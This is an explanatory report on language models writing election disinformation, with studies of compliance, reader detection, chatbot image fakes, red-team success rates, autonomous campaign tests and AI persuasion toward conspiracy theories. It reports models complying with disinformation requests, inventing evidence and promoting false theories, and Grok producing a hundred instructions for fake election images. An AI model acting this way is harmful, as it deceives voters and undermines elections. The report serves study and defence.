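# Election disinformation written by language models, and the detection and mitigation research built on the same capabilities

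## What is election disinformation written by language models, and why is research on it dual-use?

Election disinformation is false or misleading content about a vote, its candidates or its result, spread to deceive people. The same content is called misinformation when the person spreading it doesn't intend to deceive. A made-up polling date, for example, starts as disinformation and becomes misinformation when a neighbour passes it on in good faith. Until recently people had to write such material by hand. Language models can now produce it for a fraction of a cent per post, and researchers use the same models and their output to build defences.

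A language model (LLM) is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict the next word, and it writes by repeating that prediction. Safeguards are the training, filters and rules that make a model refuse harmful requests or soften its answers to them. Many developers run their models on their own computers and sell access, which lets them watch for abuse and close accounts. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it where the developer can't monitor its use. Musser (2023), in *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations*, calculated that monitoring adds little to a propagandist's costs once a usable open-weight alternative exists.

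An influence operation is an organised campaign that pushes a narrative while hiding who is behind it. *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (Goldstein et al., 2023) defines such operations by their covert or deceptive methods, so the message may be true or false. Some operations aim to persuade people, while others aim only to distract them from a story that hurts the operator.

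Election falsehoods come in a few main kinds, which an imaginary town called Eastmere can illustrate:

- **How, when and where to vote:** "Voting in Eastmere has moved to Thursday."
- **Claims about candidates:** "Councillor Finch charged her garden pond to the town."
- **Claims of fraud:** "Clerks in Eastmere counted one box of ballots twice."

A false voting date can keep people from voting without changing their opinions, and producing one requires local knowledge that foreign operators have often lacked. This is one reason Williams, Burke-Moore and colleagues (2024), in *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*, built their DisElect test around false voting details and invented accusations against politicians. Some material that keeps people from voting contains no checkable claim. In *The Tactics & Tropes of the Internet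 Research Agency*, DiResta, Shaffer and colleagues (2018) found posts that misdescribed the voting rules, and others that urged people to back a third party or to stay at home because their vote did not matter.

### Operations before language models

The Internet Research Agency (IRA) was a company in St Petersburg whose staff posed as Americans on social media before and after the 2016 US presidential election. It is the usual baseline for the cost of an operation when people do the writing. The US Senate Intelligence Committee's report *Russian Active Measures Campaigns and Interference in the 2016 U.S. Election* (2019) cites press investigations that put the staff at about 400 in 2015, working 12-hour shifts. One former employee described a quota of five political posts, ten non-political posts and 150 to 200 comments per shift. One employee earned about $700 a month, and those in the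 English-language section earned up to about $1,000. Managers penalised staff who missed the quota or recycled old posts.

These figures cover the whole company, which also targeted Russian and other foreign audiences. The US Department of Justice, in *Grand Jury Indicts Thirteen Russian Individuals and Three Russian Companies* (2018), counted just over 80 employees on the team for the United States in July 2016. The often-repeated budget of $1.25 million a month also covered a wider project. The Department of Justice later put the project's proposed budget at more than $35 million for January 2016 to June 2018, with only a portion for the United States.

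DiResta and colleagues analysed the agency's posts in the data that the platforms gave to the Senate. They counted about 10.4 million tweets from 3,841 accounts, 116,000 Instagram posts and 61,500 Facebook posts. About 6 million of the tweets were original. The totals cover 2014 to 2017, so the agency posted less than this in the election year alone.

Between 2014 and 2016, political operatives without hundreds of writers often had networks of automated accounts post identical messages, a practice known as copypasta. The repetition makes such a network easy to spot, and Twitter responded by reducing the influence of automated accounts on its list of trending topics. Copying was also easy to see in a 2017 US government consultation on net neutrality, the rules that stop internet providers from slowing or blocking websites. Pew Research Center found that only 6% of the 21.7 million comments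 were unique, and that on nine occasions more than 75,000 arrived in the same second. Identical wording does not prove deceit, since lawful petitions use form letters too, but New York's attorney general later found nearly 18 million fake comments in this case, as Fortune (2021) reported.

Copying from real people avoids some of that repetition. In October 2019 Facebook removed 50 Instagram accounts that it traced to Russia and partly linked to the IRA. François, Nimmo and Eib (2019), in *The IRACopyPasta Campaign*, found that the operators mostly reposted Americans' memes and screenshots of their tweets, probably in part to avoid writing English. When they did write their own text, they made mistakes ("What a poor logic that he has"). The copied posts also gave the accounts little personality, which may have limited their audience. One account's copy of a post by Senator Bernie Sanders got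 105 likes, while the original got more than 65,000.

Word-swapping software varies a message by replacing words with synonyms. A template with five gaps and ten choices for each gives 100,000 different texts, so a search for exact duplicates finds almost nothing. But the sentence structure and the argument stay the same. Jeff Kao used this to detect fake comments in the same consultation, as described in *More than a million pro-repeal net neutrality comments were likely faked* (HackerNoon, 2017). Kao converted each comment into a list of numbers representing its meaning, grouped comments with similar numbers, and found 1.3 million that made the same points in the same order with different synonyms.

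### Which costs fall and which remain

Musser's cost model assumes, based on press reports about Russian operations, that writers earn $1.41 to $9.53 an hour and produce about 5 to 25 posts an hour. At those rates, a human-written post costs between $0.06 and $1.91, with an expected cost of $0.44. A model-written post of about 40 tokens (the word fragments developers charge for) cost between $0.0006 and $0.0024 at 2023 prices.

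That comparison flatters the machine, because an operator who cares about quality will have someone read the drafts. Let w be the hourly wage and L the number of posts a person can write in an hour, so that a handwritten post costs w/L. Let α be how many times faster a person can review a draft than write one, p the share of drafts that are usable, and c the machine cost of a draft. A reviewed post then costs

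(w/(αL) + c) / p

and the model saves money whenever this is less than w/L. Since c is tiny, the condition is roughly α > 1/p. A person who reviews five times as fast as they write comes out ahead if more than about one draft in five is usable. Take α = 5, p = 0.5 and c = $0.01 as an illustration: the post costs about $0.20 instead of $0.44.

Musser lacked good data on α, so he varied it between 2 and 10. He found that a model saves money once about 25% of its output is usable, and that a very reliable one saves up to 70%. Before review, model text is hundreds of times cheaper than human text, so most of the remaining cost is the reviewer's wage. An operation that only wants to flood a topic can skip the review and save nearly the full difference in price.

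Fluent and varied text may matter more than the money saved. Investigators have identified fake Americans by a misused idiom or a repeated grammatical mistake, and a fluent model avoids such errors. It can also write a new text for every account, so searches for duplicates fail and operators no longer need to swap words to disguise copies. Original text helps with long articles too. Goldstein and colleagues describe how a news site run by Russian military intelligence was exposed after an editor who had received an article from one of its invented journalists noticed that they plagiarised one another. Musser's figures don't include this gain in quality.

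A language model can write profiles for new accounts, but it does not supply the established accounts or followers that help posts reach an audience. Musser notes that for some operations the accounts and the search for the right channels may cost more than the writing. Reach figures can also be misleading. Facebook's estimate that IRA posts had reached 126 million people includes everyone who scrolled past them.

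It is harder to measure whether readers believe what they see. Goldstein and colleagues cite a study of frequent Twitter users in late 2017, which found that contact with IRA accounts had no substantial effect on their political attitudes. They also cite research on the 2016 election in which 1% of Twitter users accounted for 80% of exposure to fake news. The first study covers a period a year after the vote, so it cannot show what effect the accounts had in 2016. The 2018 indictment does not settle that either, because prosecutors did not allege that the operation changed the election's outcome and did not need to. The agency did have some effects offline. In 2016 a protest and a counter-protest took place outside an Islamic centre in Houston only because the agency organised both.

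Language models are a concern because they make disinformation cheaper to produce, more varied and more fluent, which may also help it reach more people and be believed. Operations since 2024 have begun to test whether it does.

### How capabilities pass between attack and defence

A tool, dataset or finding is dual-use if it serves both harmful and protective ends. In *Charting the landscape of nefarious uses of generative artificial intelligence*, Ferrara (2024) applies the idea to generative AI in general, where the abilities that help people draft documents and translate also help them create fake personas and tailored falsehoods. The overlap is closer in election research, because protective work often requires the harmful skill itself.

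The same language model can serve as a generator, which writes false text, or as a detector, which sorts content or accounts into suspect and not suspect. A model that can write a plausible notice about a changed polling date can also recognize such a notice and compare it with the election office's announcement. A safeguard that blocks every election question stops people from generating disinformation, but it also stops people from detecting it and voters from finding out when the polls close.

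Data used to train a disinformation detector can also help someone write disinformation. A detector typically learns from labeled examples of false and genuine items, and the false items can also serve as examples for a language model to imitate, whether they come from real operations or were generated by researchers. Twitter, for example, published tweets from an IRA-backed campaign in Ghana for outside study. Goldstein and colleagues gave a language model a few of these tweets, and it produced a new one that they judged a match for the campaign's own writing. They did this to demonstrate the risk, but an operator could do the same to run a real campaign. How much a release matters depends on its uplift, meaning what it lets an attacker do that they couldn't already do. The uplift from a handful of public tweets is small.

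**Attackers can learn from a defender's verdicts what gets caught.** If anyone can submit text to a detector and see the result, an attacker can revise a draft until it passes. Attackers can learn the same thing more slowly from what platforms remove. After platforms acted against automated copypasta, some well-resourced state operators moved to personas run by hand, and the operators of the 2019 Instagram accounts went to great lengths to leave little English for investigators to examine. Defenders can also learn from their misses by training the next detector on text that was discovered later. Keeping verdicts secret slows attackers down, but it also prevents people whose posts a platform has wrongly removed from finding out why.

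### What a detector decides, and how to score it

"Detecting AI disinformation" can refer to three different tasks. Authorship detection means determining whether a person or a machine wrote a text. Veracity detection means determining whether a claim is true, whoever wrote it. Coordination detection means looking for accounts run by the same people, based on behaviour such as thousands of posts in the same second.

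Whether a text is machine-written, whether it is false, and whether it is part of a coordinated campaign are separate questions. Suppose the town clerk of Eastmere asks a language model to draft a reminder, and it correctly writes "Polls close at 8 p.m. on Tuesday". A resident with a grudge types "Polls close at noon on Tuesday" by hand, which is false. A perfect authorship detector would flag the clerk's true reminder and pass the resident's false one. If 300 fake accounts then repeat the clerk's reminder to build a following before the election, only coordination detection would reveal the campaign.

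The IRA's practices suggest that fact-checking and authorship detection would often miss parts of an influence operation. A former employee had a quota of fifteen posts per shift, ten of them non-political. Staff wrote about cakes and music to make their personas look ordinary, and such posts contain little for a fact-checker to check. The 2019 Instagram accounts reposted text that people had written, so authorship detection would have classified it as human-written.

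Researchers usually summarise a detector's performance with an F1 score, a number from 0 to 1 that combines precision (the share of flagged items that are targets) and recall (the share of targets that the detector flags). If 100 of 1,000 posts are targets and a detector flags 125 posts, 80 of them correctly, precision is 80/125, or 0.64, and recall is 80/100, or 0.80. F1 is twice their product divided by their sum, which gives 0.71. The false-positive rate is the share of non-targets that the detector flags, in this case 45 of 900, or 5%.

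Both numbers matter because targets are often rare. If the same detector is run on 10,000 posts that contain 100 targets, it still finds 80, but it also flags 5% of the 9,900 innocent posts, which is 495. About six in seven flagged posts are then innocent, and F1 drops to 0.24. A high F1 score on a test where half the items are fake therefore gives little idea of how the detector would perform on a real platform during an election, unless the researchers also report the false-positive rate.

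## Will language models write election disinformation, and can readers recognise it?

Most of the models that researchers tested in 2023 and 2024 wrote election disinformation when asked directly, and readers often mistook it for human writing. By 2026 some commercial chatbots refused nearly all such requests, but others did not, and tools that make images, video and audio remained easy to misuse.

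In *Disinformation Capabilities of Large Language Models*, one of the first systematic tests, Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues (2023) had ten models write 1,200 news articles supporting 20 false stories that fact-checkers had examined, four of them about US elections. Team members rated 840 of the articles, from seven models. Falcon, an open-weight model, mostly refused or wrote a disclaimer instead, and ChatGPT sometimes did. Vicuna, another open-weight model, and the largest version of GPT-3 rarely disagreed with a story. The models also invented names, events and statistics to support the stories.

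The models produced more objections to notorious health hoaxes, such as the claim that vaccines cause autism, than to regional stories. They readily generated text supporting the false story that Nigerians could print their own voting cards for the 2023 election. Vykopal and colleagues suspect that the training text contains too little about regional stories for a model to refute them. If so, models are also poor at refuting local election claims in general, since few people write about the polling places of one town.

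Commercial chatbots that year were hardly more cautious. Williams and colleagues cite a test in which Brewster and Sadeghi gave two of them 100 false narratives. OpenAI's ChatGPT produced content for 98 and Google's Bard for 80.

### How DisElect measured compliance

DisElect, which Williams and colleagues built mainly at the Alan Turing Institute in London, covers only elections. The team imagined running a disinformation operation around a UK election and divided the work into four stages: a news article containing a false claim, invented accounts to spread it, posts from those accounts reacting to it, and replies agreeing with the posts. Together, these look like widespread public concern to a passing reader.

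The test set has 2,200 malicious requests. Half involve false statements about the voting date, polling place or accepted forms of identification, across 50 randomly chosen towns. The other half concern 50 members of parliament (MPs): 20 Labour, 20 Conservative and 10 from other parties, with equal numbers of men and women. These requests link an MP to an invented scandal, such as misuse of campaign funds, or to an invented political decision. Every request except those for news articles also specifies a left-wing or right-wing writer.

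A model that refused everything would look perfectly safe on this set, so the team added 50 ordinary questions about elections and policies that a voter might ask in good faith. Because they used no tricks to get round refusals, the results show how models respond to direct requests.

The 13 models range from GPT-2 (February 2019) to Llama 3 (April 2024). The team ran several of the open-weight models in a compressed form that needs less memory, as an operator using a private computer might.

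They sorted the answers into four groups. In a refusal, the model openly declines. In a soft refusal, it writes text that is more neutral than requested or takes the opposite side. Unreadable or incomplete answers count as incoherent, and the rest as compliance.

Williams and colleagues used GPT-3.5 Turbo to sort about 29,000 answers, from 13 models given 2,250 requests each, because there were too many to read by hand. They checked its labels against 100 answers they had labelled themselves. Its accuracy was 96% for refusals and 86% for the other groups, with an average F1 score of 0.76. For refusals, its recall was 0.98 and its precision 0.84, so it missed very few in that sample, but about one in six of the answers it counted as refusals was something else. The published refusal rates are therefore more likely to be too high than too low. GPT-3.5 Turbo was least reliable on answers that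 declined without an obvious phrase such as an apology.

### Which requests the models refused

Only three models, Llama 2, Gemma and Gemini 1.0 Pro, refused more than 10% of the requests in any part of the test. Across all 13 models, the average refusal rate was 12.4% for requests about MPs and 6.8% for requests about voting.

Soft refusals were more frequent, at 17.5% for MPs and 21.4% for voting, but few of them were due to caution. The five oldest models produced 83.5% of all soft refusals and incoherent answers, and these models often could not do the task. When the team asked GPT-2 for a Londoner's complaint about a changed voting date, it wrote about voters in Pennsylvania.

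In the detailed results of Williams and colleagues, Gemini refused no ordinary election questions, although it was one of the three models that refused the most malicious requests. Llama 2 and Gemma did refuse some ordinary questions. These results only partly support the researchers' summary, where they state that the few models that refused malicious requests also refused ordinary election questions. A model can therefore decline some disinformation requests and still answer voters' ordinary questions, at least on this small sample. By a common rule of thumb, no refusals in 50 questions is compatible with a true refusal rate of up to about 6%.

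GPT-3.5 Turbo and Mistral refused no malicious requests, but each declined an ordinary question because it lacked current information. Newer or larger models did not refuse more. Llama 3 refused far less than Llama 2, and Gemini refused less than Gemma, a smaller Google model.

All three of the refusing models also refused much more often when asked to write as a right-wing writer than when given the same requests for a left-wing one. They refused more often when the target was a Labour MP than a Conservative or other MP, and when the target was a woman rather than a man. Refusal rates were highest for Labour women and lowest for Conservative men. The three models ranked these groups in nearly the same order, with a typical correlation of 0.90, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

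Nobody outside the companies knows for certain what causes this pattern. Williams and colleagues suggest that some politicians may appear more often in the training text, which would make their names easier for a model to recognise, or that safety training may have linked certain groups with refusal. Each MP appeared in only 20 requests, so the rates for individuals are rough. Whatever the cause, the safeguards protected some candidates better than others, and people who wanted help with a right-wing post were refused more often, which could reduce public trust in the models.

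### Whether readers could tell

In three online experiments between March and June 2024, Williams and colleagues tested whether people can recognise such text. The participants were 2,340 UK adults, 780 in each experiment. Researchers who had no part in generating the machine text wrote the human items. Each participant saw text from only one model. At each of the four stages, they read 15 items from that model and 15 human ones in random order, along with the request behind them, and marked each item as human or machine.

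The measure is humanness, the share of judgements in which readers label a machine-written item as human. If 36 of 60 readers call a model's post human, its humanness is 60%. The averages in this table cover all 13 models.

| False claim | Politics of the invented writer | Readers | Average humanness |
|---|---|---|---|
| An MP misused campaign funds | Left-wing | UK adults, balanced between left and right | 53% |
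| An MP misused campaign funds | Right-wing | UK adults, balanced between left and right | 48% |
| A local election in London has a new date | Right-wing | Londoners, mostly left-leaning | 44% |

Nine of the 13 models averaged more than 50% humanness across the experiments. Llama 3 did best with 62%, followed by Gemini 1.0 Pro with 59%. GPT-2 and T5, the two oldest models, did worst. In general, older models had lower humanness (a correlation of −0.82). Llama 2 and Gemma would have ranked near the top, but some of their items were refusals, which readers spotted easily.

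A model's size mattered less for humanness than its age. Phi-2, Mistral, Gemma and Flan-T5 have between two and seven billion parameters (the numbers that a model learns in training), so they are small enough to run on a personal computer. Their humanness was close to that of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, which OpenAI runs on its own servers. An operator would therefore have gained little humanness by using a service whose developer could watch for abuse.

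Humanness varied a good deal from item to item. About 19% of Llama 3's items reached 75% or more, but at least 12% of every model's items fell below 50%. An operator who picks the best drafts would do better than the average.

Readers' characteristics explained little about whether they accepted machine text as human. Gender and education made no measurable difference. Older readers were slightly more likely to accept it, but only in the experiment with left-wing posts about an MP. Readers further to the right were slightly more likely to accept the right-wing texts. It would be hard to use these data to pick out one especially vulnerable group for an awareness campaign.

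Williams and colleagues cite earlier experiments with similar results. Spitale and colleagues found that 697 people in five countries could not tell GPT-3's tweets from those of real Twitter users. Jakesch and colleagues found that people rely on faulty cues when they judge whether a machine wrote a text, and that a model can exploit those cues to seem more human than a person.

### What a humanness above 50% means

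A model's humanness should be compared with how often the same readers recognise human writing. A humanness above 50% doesn't by itself show that the model fools readers, because a reader who called every item human would give it 100% without judging any of them.

Let m be the humanness of the machine items and h the share of human items that readers call human. Because each reader saw equal numbers of both, the share of correct answers is

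((1 − m) + h) / 2

Suppose readers label 55% of machine-written items (m = 0.55) and 75% of human-written items (h = 0.75) as human. They are then right 60% of the time, so they can partly tell machine text from human text even though humanness is above 50%. If m and h are both 0.45, readers are right half of the time, which is no better than guessing, even though humanness is below 50%.

By this standard, the results for Llama 3 and Gemini stand out. On average, their items were called human more often than items written by people, so readers were wrong more often than right. For the other seven models above 50%, readers still called the human-written items human more often on average, so they kept some ability to tell the difference.

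Most models reached their highest humanness with posts and replies, but of the four stages, machine items beat human ones most often in news articles. Williams and colleagues think this may be because news has a fixed, polished style that is easy to imitate.

They also found that the more often readers took machine items for human, the more often they took human items for machine-written (a correlation of −0.92 across the models). The experiment cannot show whether convincing machine text makes people distrust each other's writing, because the design could produce much of the same pattern by itself. The team did not tell readers how many items were machine-written, and a reader who assumes that about half are will have to reject one human item for every machine item accepted.

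Machine text is probably harder to recognise in ordinary reading than it was in the experiment. The participants knew that it might be present and were looking for it. They also saw 15 texts by the same model side by side, which exposed repetition that someone reading a single post in a feed could not notice. Models whose texts resembled one another more had lower humanness, most clearly in the London experiment (a correlation of −0.65).

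Other features may have made the task artificially hard. The items were at most a few sentences long. In the two experiments about an MP, the team replaced names, parties and constituencies with placeholders, which removed details that a reader might have recognised as wrong. They had also chosen the MP whom the models least often refused to write about. Researchers working to a brief wrote the human items, and they may not write like angry voters or professional propagandists.

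Humanness also says nothing about belief. The participants knew that the claims were false, and nobody asked whether the texts had changed their minds.

### Local claims, costs and old models

The models did worst on false claims about local voting, which require local knowledge. Ten of the 13 had their lowest humanness in the London experiment. Llama 3 and Gemini beat the human writers on MPs but not on local voting.

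The gap is small, however, and local knowledge may not be its only cause. The London experiment used right-wing texts, so the fairest comparison is with the right-wing texts about an MP. Readers accepted those as human 48% of the time on average, compared with 44% for the London texts. About three quarters of the Londoners leaned left, compared with about half of the readers in the MP experiment. Left-leaning readers were somewhat less likely to accept right-wing texts as human, so the difference in audience may explain part of the four-point gap.

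Some of the compliance is also less alarming than it sounds. A short profile for a left-wing resident of a British town contains no falsehood, and many people might ask for one for innocent reasons. Williams and colleagues argue that developers should look for patterns of misuse across many requests, because a single request often does not reveal its purpose. They do not claim that models should refuse every request in DisElect.

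Their cost comparison covers only the news articles. According to research from 2017, a Chinese content service charged about $15 for an article of 500 to 800 words, so ten a day would cost about $4,500 a month. The same volume cost $0.30 through Gemini and about $9 with Llama 3 on a rented machine. Running a small model on a computer the operator already owns costs almost nothing. These figures leave out the wages of anyone who reviews the drafts.

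The team tested only English text, used one wording for each request, and left out Anthropic's Claude and Chinese models such as Baidu's Ernie. The newest model it tested dates from April 2024. Newer models wrote more human-sounding text throughout the study, so readers are unlikely to find text from today's models easier to recognise. Refusal rates are harder to predict because they depend on each developer's choices, which can change with every release.

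### Rejecting a falsehood and producing one

A chatbot can reject a claim when a voter asks about it and still write a post spreading that claim when a user requests one. If a resident of Eastmere asks whether Councillor Finch billed the town for her own garden pond, the chatbot may correctly answer that there is no evidence she did. It may still write a post in which an angry neighbour accuses her of it, because the user requesting the post hasn't asked whether the accusation is true. A chatbot's accuracy in answering questions is therefore weak evidence that it will refuse to write disinformation.

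The Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute at New York University, tested six chatbots between February and August 2026. Its researchers posed as people sympathetic to election conspiracy theories, basing their personas on the profiles and posts of real election deniers. They presented the chatbots with familiar falsehoods, such as claims of rigged voting machines and mass voting by non-citizens. All six rejected the claims every time, even under pressure, as Ahmed reports in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (2026).

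Lawrence Norden, who co-wrote the study, had expected worse results because chatbots tend to flatter users and give in when users push back. He told Hendrix in *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms* (2026) that the chatbots praised users for their patriotism but also gave them the facts. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies extremism and disinformation, got a similar result in *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), where no model affirmed misleading claims more than 4% of the time.

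The answers were less reliable in their details. In the Brennan Center's test, one in three responses had a factual error, one in three had broken links or misleading citations, and half had at least one of these problems. Claude, for example, correctly explained why one bribed election worker could not rig an election, but added that officials count ballots only when party observers are present, which no state requires. Many of the broken links led to federal web pages that the government had taken down.

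The claims in this test were also old, so chatbots could draw on years of published rebuttals. Norden expects most new rumours to repeat the same themes, which would help chatbots rebut them. A Texas case shows what can happen when an accusation is new and targets a particular person. On October 20, 2026, the day after early voting began, a video that was probably AI-generated falsely accused the Senate candidate James Talarico of misconduct. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* reports that the video had links to Russia and that Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated falsehoods from it.

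The chatbots did much worse when the Brennan Center's researchers asked for false content. All of them helped when asked for advice on making election images convincing. The researchers then requested a hundred sets of instructions for such images, to test whether someone could produce them at scale. Most of the chatbots refused, explaining that they would be helping to spread disinformation. Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, wrote all hundred. Its response included a warning that some of them could lead to civil unrest, but also a statement that its rules did not list election disinformation among the forbidden activities. Grok complied again in later runs.

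With these instructions, every image, video or audio tool in the study produced convincing false content. The fakes included a person stuffing ballots into a drop box, a federal memo about millions of ineligible voters, and a police-style raid on a voter registration drive. Some tools made the scene but left out the incriminating detail. Ahmed considers this a weak safeguard because users can easily add the detail back, and suggests that refusing outright would sometimes be better.

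The researchers also showed the fakes to chatbots and asked whether they were authentic. Most of the chatbots answered incorrectly, even about images they had generated themselves. Some described the events as real and credited the pictures to actual people, Norden told Hendrix. Readers who cannot judge an image may turn to a chatbot for help, and a confident wrong answer may remove a justified doubt.

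Digital labels offer a technical fix for part of this problem. Since August 2026 the California AI Transparency Act has required developers to put them in the images their tools generate, and a chatbot could check for them. In October, *Chatbots Still Bad at Spotting AI-Generated Images Despite New Law* (Ahmed, 2026) found that most chatbots were not checking for the labels.

### What developers do and what their tests show

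The Brennan Center's study mostly concerns images, video and audio. For text, the most detailed recent figures come from a developer. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (April 2026) describes a test that mixes harmful requests, such as writing election disinformation, with 300 legitimate ones, such as help with campaign material. A response counts as appropriate if the model refuses a harmful request or carries out a legitimate one, so a model can't score well by refusing to discuss elections. Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately in 100% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 99.8%.

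The models did worse in longer conversations, which Anthropic tested by simulating users who work step by step towards an influence operation with fake personas and invented content. Opus 4.7 responded appropriately in 94% of these conversations and Sonnet 4.6 in 90%. The failures matter because an operator can try again. Real attempts are not independent, but if they were, someone who made ten attempts against a model that fails 6% of the time would have a 46% chance of succeeding at least once. Repeated attempts also give Anthropic more chances to notice the misuse, and its figures leave out the monitoring and instructions it adds when it releases a model.

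In the same update, Anthropic reported its first test of whether models can plan and run a whole campaign without a person directing each step. With safeguards, its latest models refused nearly every task. Without them, only Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 completed more than half the tasks, and the company judged that these models would still need substantial human direction. The test without safeguards gives some idea of what an operator could do with an open-weight model of similar ability.

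Developers differ widely in how well their models resist requests for misinformation. *Beyond Spam Bots* (Bergmanis-Korāts and Chia, 2026) reports red-team tests of eight models for the NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence, in which between 5.75% and 80% of adversarial prompts for misinformation succeeded, depending on the model.

CyberScoop reported that OpenAI's plan for the 2026 US midterms has five parts, including reliable voting information, help with cybersecurity, watermarks for deepfakes and enforcement of its usage rules. The company works with the Associated Press on election-night vote counts and with the nonprofit Democracy Works on registration and polling places, according to Campaigns & Elections' *OpenAI Outlines Election Safeguards Ahead of Midterms*. These partnerships improve the answers voters get but don't stop users who want false text, which OpenAI has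 to address through refusals and account bans.

The Brennan Center repeated its image tests in October, shortly before the vote. Ahmed and Doyle found in *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever to Create Fake Election Images* (2026) that, of six image generators, only one company's showed real safety improvements. Ahmed reports that in the spring, ChatGPT's slower version refused to make a fake government memo without a mark showing it was fictional, while the faster version was willing to remove the mark. By October, the slower version refused to make the memo at all, and the faster one drew a cartoon instead of a realistic document.

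Two other tools had become easier to misuse. Google's Gemini no longer put a visible watermark on its images, and Meta AI produced a fake executive order on mail voting, with some garbled text, after refusing to do so in April. However, Norden told Hendrix that after the California law took effect, Gemini was the only chatbot in the Brennan Center's first round of tests that read the digital labels, and that it became better at recognising generated images and more careful in its answers.

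These measures are largely up to the companies. Before the 2024 elections, major technology companies signed an accord in Munich with promises about deceptive AI content. Norden could no longer find the accord's website or any recent reporting on whether the companies had kept those promises. *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms* (Bernard, 2026) reports that Senator Mark Warner sent technology companies a new list of recommended measures in March 2026.

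When a model fails to refuse, the company can still monitor how someone uses it over time, as Williams and colleagues recommend. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations, including influence operations, that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Companies can't monitor open-weight models this way, including the small ones that did well in DisElect.

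## Do language models persuade people of falsehoods as well as they correct them?

Talking with a language model can raise people's belief in a conspiracy theory about as much as it can lower it, if they are unsure at the start and the model is allowed to make things up. When researchers told a model to use only accurate arguments, it became much less effective at promoting the theories but remained nearly as effective at debunking them. This evidence comes from paid surveys in which people agreed to talk to a model, so the effect on an election could be much smaller.

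### Arguing for and against the same theory

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 3,996 US adults. Each participant described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, such as one about the Kennedy assassination, the moon landing or the attacks of September 11, and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. Only those who gave a rating between 25 and 75 then talked to a model, which was randomly assigned to argue for or against the theory. Afterwards they rated the theory again.

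To compare promotion and debunking fairly, the researchers chose people who neither firmly believed nor firmly rejected a theory, since committed believers and sceptics differ in many ways besides their opinion of it. They also ran the theories through an automated fact-check, which rated 91% false and 2% true.

The first three experiments used versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o. In the first two, the model had permission to invent evidence.

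| Model | Participants | Rise in belief after promotion | Fall in belief after debunking | False claims when promoting | False claims when debunking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with safeguards removed | 1,092 | 13.6 points | 12.1 points | 26.5% | 11.8% |
| Standard GPT-4o | 814 | 11.9 points | 12.9 points | 22.8% | 4.5% |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to use only accurate arguments | 818 | 4.6 points | 11.0 points | 5.9% | 4.0% |

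Without the accuracy rule, the differences between promotion and debunking are small and could be due to chance. OpenAI's safeguards made almost no difference. The standard model tried to promote the theory in 97% of conversations, the same rate as the model without safeguards.

The averages don't show how far individuals moved. In the experiment without safeguards, debunking shifted 16% of participants by 40 points or more, compared with 7% for promotion. Promotion tended to persuade many people that the theory might have some truth to it, while debunking persuaded a smaller number to give it up almost entirely.

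Participants showed little sign of noticing the false claims. In the first two experiments, they rated the promoting model's arguments as stronger than the debunking model's and said it gave them more new information. They also found it less adversarial, perhaps because it agreed with theories they had picked and found partly credible. Across all four experiments, people who trusted AI more were easier to persuade in either direction, while political identification made no reliable difference.

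After the final ratings, the researchers told everyone who had talked to a promoting model that it had probably misled them, and another model rebutted its false claims one by one. Belief then fell by 19.2 points in the experiment without safeguards, ending 5.8 points below its starting level. With standard GPT-4o, it ended 3.2 points below. The correction came within minutes, the researchers admitted they had arranged the deception, and the rebuttal covered exactly what each person had read. Someone who sees a false post about a candidate will rarely get a correction under such favorable conditions.

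### How much an accuracy rule helps

The accuracy rule worked partly by making the model change sides. In 14.8% of the conversations in which it was supposed to promote a theory, it didn't. It often began to list accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory, and these participants' belief fell by 14.4 points. In the remaining conversations the model did argue for the theory, but with only 64% of the effect that standard GPT-4o had without the rule. Together these figures roughly reproduce the measured average:

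0.852 × (0.64 × 11.9) − 0.148 × 14.4 ≈ 4.4 points

Costello and colleagues attribute the reduction largely to the conversations in which the model changed sides, but by this arithmetic the weaker arguments mattered about as much. The average rise would have been about 7.6 points if the model had never changed sides, and about 8.0 if its arguments had kept their full strength.

The comparison is limited because the researchers recruited the three groups separately and did not preregister the third experiment. Participants in that experiment were also about ten years younger on average, although age was not reliably linked to how much people's views shifted.

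Some of the effect remained under the rule, because a model can mislead people with true statements. Suppose Eastmere's clerks moved a ballot box after dark because the count was in another building. A model could suggest fraud without making a false claim by mentioning the box, the hour and the lack of witnesses but leaving out the reason. In the quarter of promoting conversations with the most accurate claims, belief still rose by 10.7 points in the first experiment, 11.5 in the second and 5.1 in the third.

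Costello and colleagues present the rule as a proof of concept, since a determined operator could get round it. Anyone who runs an open-weight model chooses its instructions and can simply leave the rule out. It is more useful where a developer builds it into a service, and the fourth experiment tested whether developers had done something similar. It gave 1,272 people one of four newer models with its ordinary safeguards and, again, permission to invent evidence. These are the results when the models had instructions to promote a theory:

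| Model | Conversations in which it complied | False claims | Change in belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 40.7% | +23.2 points |
| Grok 4 | 94% | 82.1% | +20.9 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 88.6% | +16.1 points |
| GPT-5.2 | 21% | 3.6% | −14.0 points |

GPT-5.2 argued against the theory in 62.5% of these conversations and openly declined in another 15.6%. A capable commercial model can therefore resist such instructions, but the results for the other three models show that this was not yet normal. When those three debunked theories instead, Claude lowered belief by 17.1 points, Grok by 18.5 and Gemini by 25.3.

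Claude's compliance is surprising given its near-perfect scores on single requests in Anthropic's own election tests, but the results don't contradict each other because the models and tasks differ. A model that refuses to write election disinformation may still argue for a false theory when an operator sets it up to do so.

### What people believe and what they would post

Participants in the fourth experiment also wrote a mock social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and rated how likely they were to share it. After debunking, the proportion who would post in favour of the theory fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the proportion who would post against it rose by 22.2 points.

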